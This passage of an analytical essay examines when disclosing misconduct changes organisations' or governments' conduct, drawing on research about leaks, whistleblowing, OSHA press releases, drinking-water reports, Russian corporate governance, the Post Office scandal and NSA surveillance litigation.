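Another reply is that exposure deters people who are never exposed themselves. A minister who has watched a colleague lose his job over a leaked memo may decide against a similar scheme. Counts of famous leaks will miss that decision because no newspaper will report it. This is a modest version of Assange's theory, and it could be true even though the ambitious version failed.

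Both replies are reasonable, but they can also be used to deny that any disclosure has failed. If an effect can take twenty years and come about in any way, people will eventually find something to credit to the disclosure. Those making these replies should say beforehand which conduct they expect to fall, by when, and where. If disclosure deters misconduct, for example, misconduct should fall more among organisations that saw a close neighbour get caught than among similar organisations that didn't.

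The claim that information was never the constraint would be seriously weakened if officials who had long had both the facts and the power to act repeatedly acted only after publication, and reporters had not worked with them beforehand. It would also be weakened if stronger public reactions were regularly followed by more reform. Protess and colleagues looked for this second pattern and did not find it, but they examined only six cases.

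### Finding a better reason

*The Public Life of Secrets* (Bail 2015) proposes a mechanism to explain why a government might do more of something after getting caught. A leak shows that officials have been saying one thing and doing another. Leakers are often hard to attack because they are anonymous or widely admired, officials may consider the secret activity too vital to disown, and staying silent invites reporters to keep digging. So officials invent a new public explanation that makes the secret activity look like a natural part of a respectable existing policy.

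Bail illustrates the theory with British statements about terrorism between 2000 and 2008. After the September 11 attacks, Tony Blair's government insisted that terrorism had nothing to do with Islam and promised not to target Muslims more than anyone else. In May 2004 a leak revealed a secret counterterrorism programme that dealt only with Muslims. Ministers declined to comment, but within about a month the government began to explain terrorism as a result of weak ties between ethnic groups. It argued that Muslims had the fewest such ties, so it made sense to pay them special attention. It distributed more than £80 million to community organisations to build these ties. One of Bail's interviewees said that segregation was an easier problem to talk about because the government could tackle it.

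In July 2005 four bombers killed themselves and 52 other people in London. The government angrily rejected suggestions that the Iraq war had contributed. Leaked documents then showed that its own analysts had warned, a month before the bombings, that Iraq was motivating terrorist activity in Britain. Critics had been saying so for two years. As with the Pentagon Papers, the new information was that the government privately agreed with them. Blair told reporters that he had never denied a connection. His government then began to describe Iraq and domestic counterterrorism as two fronts in one battle of ideas, in which moderate Muslims would defeat extremists.

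Another leak, in July 2006, undermined that explanation as well. The government had adopted three of the 64 recommendations from the Muslim leaders it consulted, and the leak showed that officials had planned at least one of those three before the consultation began. By 2008 the government was describing terrorists as enemies of diversity, comparable to white racist gangs, and one of its senior members had called their attacks "anti-Islamic" activity.

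Bail argues that each new explanation was further from what officials believed about the causes of terrorism, so they had to do more of their real work in secret. This gave more people something to leak. He calls the result a downward spiral of deception and disclosure.

The evidence is much better for the first half of this argument than for the second. Bail analysed the government's public documents, interviewed 32 policymakers and officials, and spent ten months observing the policy process. This work shows that the explanations changed and that some insiders saw them as cover. But he had no access to the closed meetings where officials decided how to respond to leaks, and he says he is not testing whether the new explanations changed policy. Other events could also account for the shifts. Any government would have needed a new account of terrorism after British-born men bombed London,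 and Gordon Brown replaced Blair in June 2007, so some of the last set of statements came from a different prime minister.

To show that leaks entrench conduct, researchers would have to measure the conduct itself, for example by counting the people the secret programme monitored before and after each leak. A lasting fall in that number would count against Bail's spiral, however cynical the official explanations became. Evidence that governments change their explanations just as often when nothing has leaked would also count against it.

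### Making it legal

A government caught breaking the law can respond by changing the law. In December 2005 the New York Times reported that George W. Bush had authorised the National Security Agency to monitor international calls and emails of people inside the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 appeared to require. A few congressional leaders and two judges of the surveillance court already knew about the programme. Bush confirmed it the day after the report and defended it as necessary.

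Congress eventually passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each, even though this also picks up their conversations with Americans. The surveillance court reviews the general procedures, not each target. The Act also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over the help they had given. Customers had been bringing these lawsuits, which were one of the few ways ordinary people could penalize anyone involved.

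In the sceptics' view, the disclosure made a legally doubtful programme secure. Before 2005 the people running it had to worry about its exposure. In 2008 Congress passed a statute authorising it, then renewed the statute in 2012. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed large-scale collection under the statute, but Congress renewed it again in 2018 and 2024.

But the statute also imposed limits. It required a court order to target an American abroad, which had previously needed only the Attorney General's approval. It banned targeting a foreigner as a pretext for listening to an American. It also required inspectors general to review the old programme, and it had an expiry date, so Congress had to keep voting on whether to renew it.

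Which side is right depends largely on whether the 2008 Act is compared with the 1978 Act or with the agency's practice in 2005. The 2008 Act allows more surveillance than the text of the 1978 Act did, but it added a court and some written rules to a programme that in 2005 had rested on little beyond the president's authorisation. People who care most about the rule of law tend to compare the two Acts and conclude that the lawbreakers won. The comparison with 2005 is more relevant to whether disclosure changed conduct. The best evidence would be how many Americans' communications the agency collected without a warrant before and after the 2008 Act. If the number fell, legalisation did not entrench the practice. The government has never published the figures needed for this comparison, so the case supports the sceptics only in part.

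The disclosure also may not have been the main cause of the Act. Intelligence officials had their own reasons to want a new law, since the 1978 Act predated email and much foreign traffic by then passed through equipment in the United States. They might have asked Congress for something similar even if the Times had never published the story.

### What other people learn from it

Exposure can also make governments that had been following the rules less willing to continue. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations of international rules can convince other countries that violations are common. A government that gave up nuclear weapons on the understanding that its neighbours would do the same may reconsider if it learns that several of them are cheating. Carnegie and Carson argue that this is why states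 that want the rules to survive sometimes keep quiet about violations they discover.

The same thing could happen among companies. Suppose twenty factories can each save 3 by dumping waste in a river, and the fine for dumping is 10. One manager believes two of her competitors dump and knows the regulator has fined one of them. She puts her own chance of a fine at 50%, so she doesn't dump, because the fine would cost her 5 on average and she would save only 3. Then a newspaper reveals that twelve factories dump and that the regulator has still fined only one. Her estimate drops to one in twelve, which lowers the average cost to about 0.8, well below what she would save. She also now knows that most of her competitors have been undercutting her.

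Publicizing misconduct can help people act together against it, but it can also show them how many others are getting away with it. The effect depends on whether punishment follows. If the regulator fined all twelve factories the next month, the same article would make the manager more careful. Carnegie and Carson's mechanism therefore applies best to violations that nobody punishes. Evidence against it would be a group of rule-followers who learn of widespread, unpunished cheating and keep complying at the same rate.

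Who makes the criticism also matters. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that governments often defy foreign criticism of their human rights record, especially when it comes from a rival. A leader can tell voters that the accusation is an attack on the nation and gain support by refusing to give in. Domestic critics of the abuse then seem to be taking the enemy's side. This can happen even when the accusation is accurate and everyone in the country already knows the facts.

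Criticism from an ally is harder to dismiss in this way, and the government doesn't want to lose the ally's aid, trade or military support. But allies are reluctant to speak because they value the relationship too. Terman's argument implies that much of the loudest criticism comes from countries with the least influence over the target, which would make shaming look ineffective on average even if it works well when it comes from allies. Evidence that governments give way to rivals as often as to allies over comparable abuses would weaken her argument. If she is right, a human rights group with a fully documented report may do better to take it to the offending government's main arms supplier than to its enemies.

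## The case that effects depend on who can impose a cost

Some researchers think that who the audience is matters for most disclosures, not only for criticism of governments. They argue that a disclosure works when it reaches people who are able and willing to punish the misconduct enough to outweigh its benefits, and fails otherwise, however many people read it. They draw on research into whistleblowers and into laws that force organisations to publish facts about themselves.

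### What the organisation depends on

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli describe whistleblowing as four decisions. An employee decides whether something she has seen is wrong, then whether to report it. The people who run the organisation decide whether to stop it, then whether to punish her. A whistleblower by definition lacks the authority to stop the activity herself, so she needs somebody else to act.

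Near and Miceli define one party's power over another by how much the other depends on it. How managers respond to a complaint therefore depends partly on how much the organisation needs the misconduct. If a company can open sales offices in a country only by bribing officials, its managers will resist giving up the bribes and are more likely to punish anyone who reports the bribery. If they can open the same offices legally, they lose little by stopping.

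Outsiders can change this calculation. If an employee warns managers that a profitable product the company relies on injures people, they may stop making it because customers could sue if the story got out. As Near and Miceli put it, an informed public can make the activity more costly than its alternatives.

Managers also have less freedom to retaliate against an employee they can't easily replace. She could leave and take her knowledge with her, and outsiders may find her more credible. Near and Miceli therefore expect more retaliation in large organisations, which can more easily give one person's work to another. They also expect employees to report more often if they have other job prospects or support from family and friends.

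The recipient of the complaint matters too, because employees are less likely to report to someone they don't trust to bring about change. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* notes that Near and Miceli's later work counts the wrongdoer as a separate party. This is useful because a company can dismiss a clerk who takes bribes much more easily than a founder who brings in most of its contracts. So the result can depend on the whistleblower, the recipient, the wrongdoer, the wrongdoing itself and the organisation.

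These were proposals for research more than findings. In 1985 Near and Miceli knew of one study that had tested whether an organisation's dependence on the whistleblower affects retaliation, and its measures were crude and its results mixed. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), they presented a model of when whistleblowers get wrongdoing stopped, but still described empirical research on the question as "woefully absent".

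Some early evidence does not fit well with the theory that effects depend on who can impose a cost. In *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, Near, Dworkin and Miceli (1993) reviewed studies of American federal employees before and after a legal change, of states with and without whistleblower laws, and of staff whose job includes reporting wrongdoing. Organisations' own procedures seemed to make them respond better to whistleblowers, but legal procedures did not. This may be because a law can protect whistleblowers without penalising the wrongdoing, or because organisations that set up their own procedures were already more willing to listen.

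### The action cycle

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil ask why some disclosure laws work and others don't. Their answer relies on an "action cycle", which Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, break into six steps:

1. A law requires an organisation to disclose something.
2. New information reaches the public.
3. The people who might use it, such as shoppers or investors, take it into account.
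4. They change what they do.
5. The organisation notices and works out what the change means for it.
6. It responds, perhaps by changing its conduct.

The favourite example in *Full Disclosure* is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. In most American communities, inspectors know which kitchens are dirty, but their reports stay in government files. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display the letter grade from their latest inspection in the window, where customers see it while deciding where to eat. Managers can see when customers go elsewhere. *Full Disclosure* cites early research that found higher revenue for restaurants with high grades, lower revenue for those with a C, better hygiene and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. Inspectors already had the information, and the grades gave it to customers, who could impose a cost by eating elsewhere.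 The research was early, though, and hospital admissions can fall for other reasons.

Disclosure often fails to change conduct because the people who get the information can't do much with it. Rules requiring employers to label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions where they were. Hospital patients are in a similar position. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. State laws on disclosing errors still proved ineffective, according to Fung and colleagues. Errors were hard to define and verify, patients mostly relied on their doctors' advice, and location and insurance limited their choices.

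The cycle can also fail because the organisation doesn't respond, or responds slowly. A company might cut pollution to protect its reputation, but not because some residents have moved away, since their leaving hardly affects its profits. Car makers that notice buyers avoiding a model that rolls over easily may still need three or four years to design a new one.

Even an audience with power may use it for its own purposes. American laws that disclose where convicted sex offenders live were meant to help residents avoid them, but *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) reports that some neighbours used the information to attack them. Mortgage disclosure laws give information to regulators, whose power is more suitable. American banks must publish their lending by race, income and neighbourhood, and regulators can consider these figures when deciding whether to approve a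 merger, so a bank that wants to merge may have a reason to change its lending even if it doesn't care what its critics think.

Organisations sometimes respond before anyone has used the information. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on it became public. Like the officials in Protess and colleagues' cases who announced reforms early, they seem to have acted on the reaction they expected.

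However, companies may not keep their promises to cut pollution, and reported pollution can fall without an actual cut. Fung and colleagues note that total reported releases did fall, but that some companies may have switched to unlisted and possibly more toxic chemicals, and others only changed how they estimated their pollution. They therefore distinguish a policy that has effects, because people change their behaviour, from one that is effective, because those changes serve its purpose.

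### A simple model

The conditional view can be reduced to a comparison. An organisation continues its misconduct while

B > p × S,

where B is its gain from the misconduct, S is the size of the sanction and p is the probability of suffering it. Sanctions here also include lost contracts, strikes and anything else that costs the organisation something.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 100 from misconduct and has a 0.02 probability of a 1,000 sanction. The expected sanction is 20, so the company continues. A newspaper then runs the story on its front page, but the regulator has known the facts for years and customers have no other supplier, so the probability stays at 0.02 and the company still continues. Later an employee gives a prosecutor emails proving that executives approved the misconduct. If this raises the probability to 0.2, the expected sanction is 200, and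 stopping is cheaper.

The company breaks even on its misconduct when the probability of a sanction is 0.1. Evidence that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.08 would quadruple the expected sanction without changing the company's conduct. A minor revelation that then raised it to 0.12 would stop the misconduct, and would probably get all the credit. This is one way an old story can suddenly have an effect after several tellings that had none.

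A large penalty has little effect if nobody expects to pay it. American unions could face significant penalties for failing to file financial reports or filing false ones, but the Department of Labor checked only a small percentage of the reports and imposed modest penalties. Many reports were late or incomplete, according to *Full Disclosure*.

Near and Miceli's two kinds of dependence also fit the model. B is the gain from misconduct over the best lawful alternative. If a new process would let the company earn 90 of its 100 lawfully, the misconduct adds only 10, and even the original expected sanction of 20 exceeds that gain.

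The company's choice can depend on who the whistleblower is. Suppose it could cut the probability from 0.2 to 0.05 by discrediting the employee who supplied the emails. If discrediting her costs 30, the company faces a total cost of 80, so it discredits her and continues. If she also runs its most important project, and losing her would raise the cost of discrediting her to 60, the total is 110 and the company does better to stop.

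### What the model leaves out

The managers who decide whether a company continues its misconduct may not bear the cost of getting caught. Suppose a manager's bonus from the misconduct is 5 and he would lose 10 if the company were caught. If the probability of getting caught is 0.2, his own expected loss is only 2, so he continues, even though the company as a whole would do better to stop. Raising the company's fine won't change his decision unless directors or shareholders make him bear part of it.

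Shame can stop someone who faces no sanction. For example, a manager may end a practice because his daughter has read about it. Shame could count as a cost, but it is very hard to estimate beforehand and may fade if the story keeps coming back.

Identity can make people more or less responsive to criticism. Nurses who think of themselves as caring people may stop a routine practice once someone describes it as neglect. But Terman's work on shaming suggests that criticism meant to punish a leader can help them instead when it comes from a foreign rival, because they can gain support by defying it.

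Leaders also compete with one another, so a deputy who wants the chief executive's job can use a scandal that poses no danger to the company. Leaders act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be badly wrong, as Nixon's was when he blamed a conspiracy for the Pentagon Papers.

Because of these gaps, the model is useful only when the people deciding would personally feel the sanction and have a reasonable idea of how likely it is.

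### Whether the view is circular

Critics can object that this view only says that disclosure works when someone powerful acts. Its defenders can say that the audience had leverage whenever the misconduct stops and lacked it whenever the misconduct continues. The model makes this easier because they can describe almost any result afterwards as a change in p. Even the example of the five directors who act after hearing the safety records read aloud fits the model, since publicity raised the chance that they would dismiss their chief executive.

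To avoid this, defenders have to say beforehand what should fall and by when, as do those who claim that effects are slow. They should also name the people who will learn of the misconduct and what those people can do about it, such as cancelling a contract, refusing a licence or suing. They should estimate how likely those people are to act, what that would cost the accused, and what stopping the misconduct would cost instead. They have to base all of this on evidence such as contracts, laws and past enforcement, not on the outcome they are trying to explain.

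Suppose a newspaper reports the same safety violations at two care homes. One gets most of its income from a county contract that is due for renewal in six months, and the county has cancelled several such contracts before. The other has private residents who can't easily move. The conditional view predicts that violations will fall more at the first home than at the second before the renewal date. If they fall equally at both, the county's leverage probably didn't cause the decline. If they fall at neither, defenders of the view can't later claim that the county never had any leverage.

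One such comparison would be weak evidence, since the homes may differ in other ways. A researcher could sort many disclosures by leverage before looking at the outcomes, or have someone who doesn't know the outcomes do the sorting.

### Where the views part

People who stress publicity, people who doubt that exposure does much, and people who hold the conditional view disagree on three main points.

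The views differ on whether a disclosure needs to reach a new audience. If publicity works by letting people act together, it may be enough for those who already knew the facts to learn that others know them too. On the conditional view, a disclosure is likely to have more effect when it reaches someone with a power that those who already knew lacked or wouldn't use. Sceptics expect little effect in either case, because they think those who could act usually have the facts already.

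On the conditional view, disclosure changes conduct only when someone has leverage, meaning the power to penalise the misconduct. Opponents can answer that shame is sometimes enough, or that a crowd acting together gains a power that none of its members had alone. Sceptics doubt that even real leverage has lasting effects, since a government can legalise what it was doing and a company can move the conduct elsewhere. Evidence that misconduct regularly fell and stayed down where nobody could penalise it would seriously weaken the conditional view.

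The remaining dispute is whether a disclosure is weaker when the discloser depends on the accused. Near and Miceli's account suggests that it is, because the accused can more easily silence people who need something from it. If only the facts and the audience matter, who pays the discloser makes no difference. But dependent people are often the ones who know most, and an employee who risks her salary to speak may be more believable than a competitor who risks nothing. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare people who do the same job under different arrangements, such as auditors paid by the company they inspect and auditors paid by someone else.

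## Which audience has to learn of it

Workplace safety in the United States offers a good case for studying whether a disclosure needs a new audience, because the facts were already on file and only the readership changed.

### Other employers and their workers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces, fines those that break safety rules, and posts the results in an online database. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. The employer and OSHA already knew about the violations, so the people who learned of them from the releases were mainly others nearby and in the same industry.

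The economist Matthew Johnson (2017) used the cut-off as a natural experiment in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Johnson compared inspections over the next three years at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres of workplaces fined just above and just below the cut-off. A press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at each nearby facility, a fall of 73%. Serious accidents also became less common.

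OSHA told only its own staff about the cut-off, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine down to just under $40,000, and Johnson found no suspicious cluster of fines just below it. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or complaint, and a press release might change which workplaces have accidents or complaints. Johnson therefore measured violations at inspections that OSHA had planned for other reasons.

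*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does, because a single release reaches many workplaces. In Johnson's 2022 slides on the paper, similar workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. The paper's 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of 40 inspections, so the figure of 210 is less certain than the direction of the effect.

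Johnson's results suggest that managers improved safety mostly because they worried about how their workers would react, though the article may also have reminded them of OSHA's fines or made them fear being in the newspaper next. Compliance improved a great deal where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not at all where unions were weak. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) says the likeliest explanation is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage to make demands. This is plausible but less certain than the main result, because unions weren't assigned to places at random, and areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways.

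Workers also responded directly. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry after an OSHA press release. The rise was larger when news outlets covered the release or it mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme. Workers learned that OSHA acts on this kind of problem, and perhaps where to report it, though they learned nothing new about their own employer.

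Heese and Leonelli found that the extra tips led OSHA to detect more violations, whereas Johnson found fewer violations. Both can be right, because tips send inspectors to workplaces where something is probably wrong, while Johnson counted violations at inspections that no tip had prompted. Injuries fell in both studies, which is better evidence of safer workplaces than either count of violations.

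The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), an opinion piece that called for its return. If Johnson is right, compliance should have worsened afterwards where unions are strong and changed little elsewhere.

### Customers who can't go elsewhere

American water suppliers have long had to report violations of drinking water standards to the authorities. A 1996 law required them to tell their customers too, in an annual report that first covered violations from 1998. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available.

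For *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and compared those that had to mail the report with those that didn't. Mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, also by Bennear and Olmstead, reports that the more serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

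Households can't easily punish a water company. They could move to another town or buy bottled water, but they drink only a tiny part of the water they use. Bennear and Olmstead therefore thought that suppliers were responding to political pressure, or to the prospect of it. They thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned anything from compiling the reports, since suppliers already had to monitor violations and report them to the state.

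The same two economists and a third got different results in a larger study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), which used records from 46,900 water systems between 1990 and 2001. Across the country, systems with 500 customers or fewer only had to provide a report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it in a local newspaper or somewhere similar, and those with 100,000 or more had to put it online as well as mail it. Baker and colleagues paired systems above each threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed after 1998.

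Health violations fell by about 33% at systems that had to publish the report, relative to those that didn't. In the main test, also having to mail it made no significant difference. The reduction lasted through all four years of data after the law took effect. Baker and colleagues found no effect when they tested false start dates of 1994, 1995, 1996 and 1997, so the two groups were probably not already diverging before the law.

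If customer pressure caused the improvement, it should probably have been larger where customers were richer, better educated or more likely to support environmental rules. Baker and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this. They now think the most likely explanation is that operators learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes, though they had no data on those processes. Bennear and Olmstead had found roughly the same explanation unlikely in the Massachusetts study. The two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because an operator who has known for years that his water fails its tests may only look for the cause once he has to publish the failures.

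Mailing may still matter. When Baker and colleagues left out systems with more than 10,000 customers and adjusted for size, the effect of publishing disappeared. The larger systems, which had to mail their reports, may therefore account for much of the national result. In an alternative model that tested all the requirements together, mailing had a small additional benefit.

Recorded violations are also an imperfect measure of water quality. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts systems, found that some avoided violations of the main rule on bacteria by taking extra samples. Suppose a system breaks the rule when more than 5% of its samples are contaminated. With 3 contaminated samples out of 50, it has a violation, but if it takes ten more and all are clean, the rate drops to 5% and the violation disappears, even though the water is no safer. Some of the apparent benefit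 of disclosure could have come from suppliers taking more extra samples once they knew customers would see the results, although neither disclosure study shows that they did.

So customers may have mattered here without doing anything. The suppliers knew that customers could now find out, and that may have been enough.

### Foreign investors

Large shareholders in Russian companies around the year 2000 could often enrich themselves at the expense of small ones, for instance by selling company assets cheaply to another business they owned. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) found that coverage in the Anglo-American press made companies more likely to reverse such violations between 1999 and 2002. Zingales says in a summary of the paper that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the probability of a reversal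 by five percentage points.

Newspapers may write about the worst violations, which companies may be more likely to reverse anyway. Dyck and colleagues therefore needed articles that appeared for reasons unrelated to how bad the violation was. They found them through the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that deliberately used the press to shame Russian companies in which it held shares.

The Hermitage fund lobbied journalists about the companies in its portfolio, so those companies got more coverage than others that treated their small shareholders equally badly. If the portfolio companies also reversed more of their violations, the additional coverage is a plausible cause. Dyck and colleagues used the fund's holdings at the start of the period, which it couldn't have bought in response to a later scandal. They still found an effect of coverage.

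This method only works if owning shares in a company had no other influence on reversals. Hermitage could also have sued, complained to regulators or argued with managers in private, and any of these might have worked without any articles. It may also have bought shares in companies that it thought it could improve. The estimate of five percentage points is therefore rough.

Foreign readers mattered partly because Russian companies cared about their reputation abroad, and partly because the coverage pushed Russian regulators to act. The regulators already knew what was happening in Moscow, but the fact that foreign investors were reading about it in an English newspaper seems to have given them a reason to do something about it. Zingales adds that coverage worked only when the behaviour violated widely accepted social norms. Even a large readership would have made little difference if most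 people considered the practice normal business.

The Financial Times had much less success at first with Wirecard, a German payments company. It published a series of articles on possible misconduct, but people largely dismissed them as rumours. HEC Paris' *How Community Structure and Social Connections Catalyze Corporate Scandals* describes the German business community as fairly homogeneous and says its members saw the accusations as a threat to the whole financial technology sector. Once Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, people had even more to lose by speaking out. The scandal broke only when billions of dollars turned out to be missing.

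### People who share the disgrace

Wirecard is one of several examples in HEC Paris' article, which is mostly about a study of sexual abuse by Catholic priests. Alessandro Piazza and Julien Jourdan studied why abuse became public in some places and stayed hidden in others. The Catholic Church in the United States suited their study because abuse had occurred nearly everywhere. About 10,000 people made allegations covering 1950 to 2002, against more than 4,000 clergymen in 90% of dioceses.

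Piazza and Jourdan combined records of individual cases and their media coverage with census data on the communities around the 176 dioceses. Abuse was less likely to become public where the population was ethnically homogeneous and where the Church was more deeply embedded in local life. It was more likely to become public where people had many places to socialise, such as bowling alleys and community centres.

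Their explanation is that a scandal also taints people close to the wrongdoer. If nearly everyone in town belongs to the same group as the priest, nearly everyone has something to lose when the story comes out. In a more divided town, some people can condemn the abuse without disgracing themselves. Places to meet then help because people can compare rumours and find that several of them have heard the same thing. This is close to Chwe's account of common knowledge.

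These correlations are hard to interpret. Nobody can count the abuse that never came to light, so a diocese with little coverage may have hidden its cases well or had fewer of them. Ethnically mixed areas also tend to be cities, which have more newspapers and lawyers. The study measures whether misconduct became public, not whether bishops then removed the priests.

Disclosing misconduct to outsiders can work even when insiders knowing about it wasn't enough, partly because outsiders don't share the disgrace. A parishioner may know as much about a priest's misconduct as a reporter from another city does, but she has to face her neighbours at Mass on Sunday.

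### Voters and the Post Office

The British Post Office scandal seems to be the best example of a mass audience achieving what specialists couldn't. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that weren't real. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, make up the difference, and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon, including some that other authorities brought. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or savings.

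The facts came out slowly:

- May 2009: the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses.
- July 2013: investigators hired by the Post Office, under pressure from MPs, reported defects in the system.
- August 2015: the BBC's Panorama programme broadcast the subpostmasters' case on national television, with a former Fujitsu employee among its witnesses.
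- December 2019: the Post Office settled a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters for £57.75 million. Days later the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.
- April 2021: the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In June the government gave a public inquiry the power to compel witnesses, and it began public hearings in February 2022.
- January 1 to 4, 2024: ITV broadcast a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. On January 10 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to quash the convictions all at once.
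- May 24, 2024: the law for England, Wales and Northern Ireland received royal assent. Scotland passed its own soon afterwards.

Readers of Computer Weekly already knew almost everything in ITV's drama. Nine days after the first episode, the government made a promise it hadn't made in the four years since the High Court's judgment. Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, said she would return an honour after more than a million people signed a petition about it. It is hard to believe that all of this would have happened in the same fortnight without the drama.

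However, the Post Office had almost entirely stopped the prosecutions a decade before the drama. In July 2013, after the investigators' report, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had testified for it without mentioning bugs he knew about. A handful of lawyers and managers read that advice. The Post Office then brought very few cases based on Horizon, but spent years denying that anything was wrong with the earlier ones. Informing those few people helped end the prosecutions, but getting the victims a quick remedy took a much larger audience.

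Much of that remedy was under way before the broadcast. The government had set up compensation schemes and, in 2023, had offered £600,000 to each person whose conviction the courts had overturned. A bill to extend the time for paying compensation was before Parliament. In December 2023 the government's advisory board on compensation urged it to overturn all the convictions. Some MPs had campaigned with subpostmasters and journalists for years, much as officials had worked with reporters in the American investigations that Protess and colleagues studied.

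The drama seems to have sped up the government's response and made ministers willing to have Parliament overrule the courts, a constitutionally awkward step. They had been reluctant to do this, so each convicted person had to appeal separately, and many did not want to go back to court. Fewer than a hundred had cleared their names in the three years before the broadcast, and at that rate the rest would have needed more than twenty years. After the broadcast, ministers faced millions of angry viewers, with an election due within about a year. Dozens of people who thought they might also be victims contacted lawyers.

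The drama probably couldn't have done this without the 2019 judgment. A national television audience had seen the subpostmasters' case in 2015, but the Post Office was still insisting that Horizon was reliable and no court had said otherwise, so ministers could treat it as a dispute between a company and its contractors. From 2019 to 2023 ministers had the court's findings but much less public pressure, and they moved slowly. In January 2024 they had both the findings and the pressure. This is only one case, and the drama may also have succeeded because it was better television than a documentary, or because the election was closer. But the case suggests that mass attention works best when some authority has already established the facts.

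### When a small audience is enough

The sceptics are right that somebody with the power to act often has the facts already, as OSHA, the Massachusetts state authorities and the British government did. But telling other people can still make more difference than the sceptics conclude. The strongest evidence for this comes from OSHA's press releases, because Johnson could compare publicised violations with very similar ones that OSHA was much less likely to publicise.

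The evidence only partly supports the publicity argument. Workers and investors may have acted because they knew others had read the same article, or because they were hearing the news for the first time, and none of these studies separates the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by sending the same safety report privately to every worker in some factories and reading it aloud at a meeting in others.

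For workplace safety, the audience was local employers and workers who read a regional newspaper or a trade publication, so mass attention was not necessary. In Russia, a few foreign investors were probably enough. Water suppliers may have improved mainly because their customers could read the reports, whether or not many did. Voters mattered more in the Post Office case because the remaining obstacle was political, and only Parliament could quash hundreds of convictions at once. A discloser who wants a factory to fix its machines may therefore do better with the local paper than with a national broadcaster, and one who wants an AI developer to change its conduct might start with its staff and recruits.

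## What power the disclosure gives its audience

In May 2006, five months after the disclosure of George W. Bush's wiretapping programme, USA Today reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was also collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans. Verizon and BellSouth, two of the three companies it named, denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it couldn't confirm that they had. The collection continued for nine more years. Millions of people could read about it but had no way to stop it. That began to change in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order.

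### What the leaked order proved

Some phone customers had already tried to use the USA Today story in court. The writer Studs Terkel and others sued AT&T, accusing it of giving their phone records to the government. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security, so AT&T could neither confirm nor deny the story. In July 2006 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed the case because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that AT&T had done so.

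They lacked what American courts call standing. A plaintiff has to show that the conduct she is challenging has injured her or is certainly about to. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had the same problem in the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). They were challenging Section 702, the part of the 2008 surveillance law that lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They talked regularly to foreigners who seemed likely targets, but the majority said their claim of injury relied on five guesses:

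1. The government would target the foreigners they talked to.
2. It would do so under Section 702 and not under some other power.
3. The surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those intercepted.

The plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone had monitored them, because the government keeps its targets secret. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting their messages. The Supreme Court replied that the plaintiffs had to prove standing themselves, and that under such a procedure a terrorist could sue to find out whether he was under surveillance.

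Dissenting for four of the nine justices in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, Breyer (2013) wrote that interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. A hypothetical calculation supports him. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen with one foreign contact is about 33%. But a lawyer with ten such contacts has about a 98% chance of at least one interception, if the contacts are independent.

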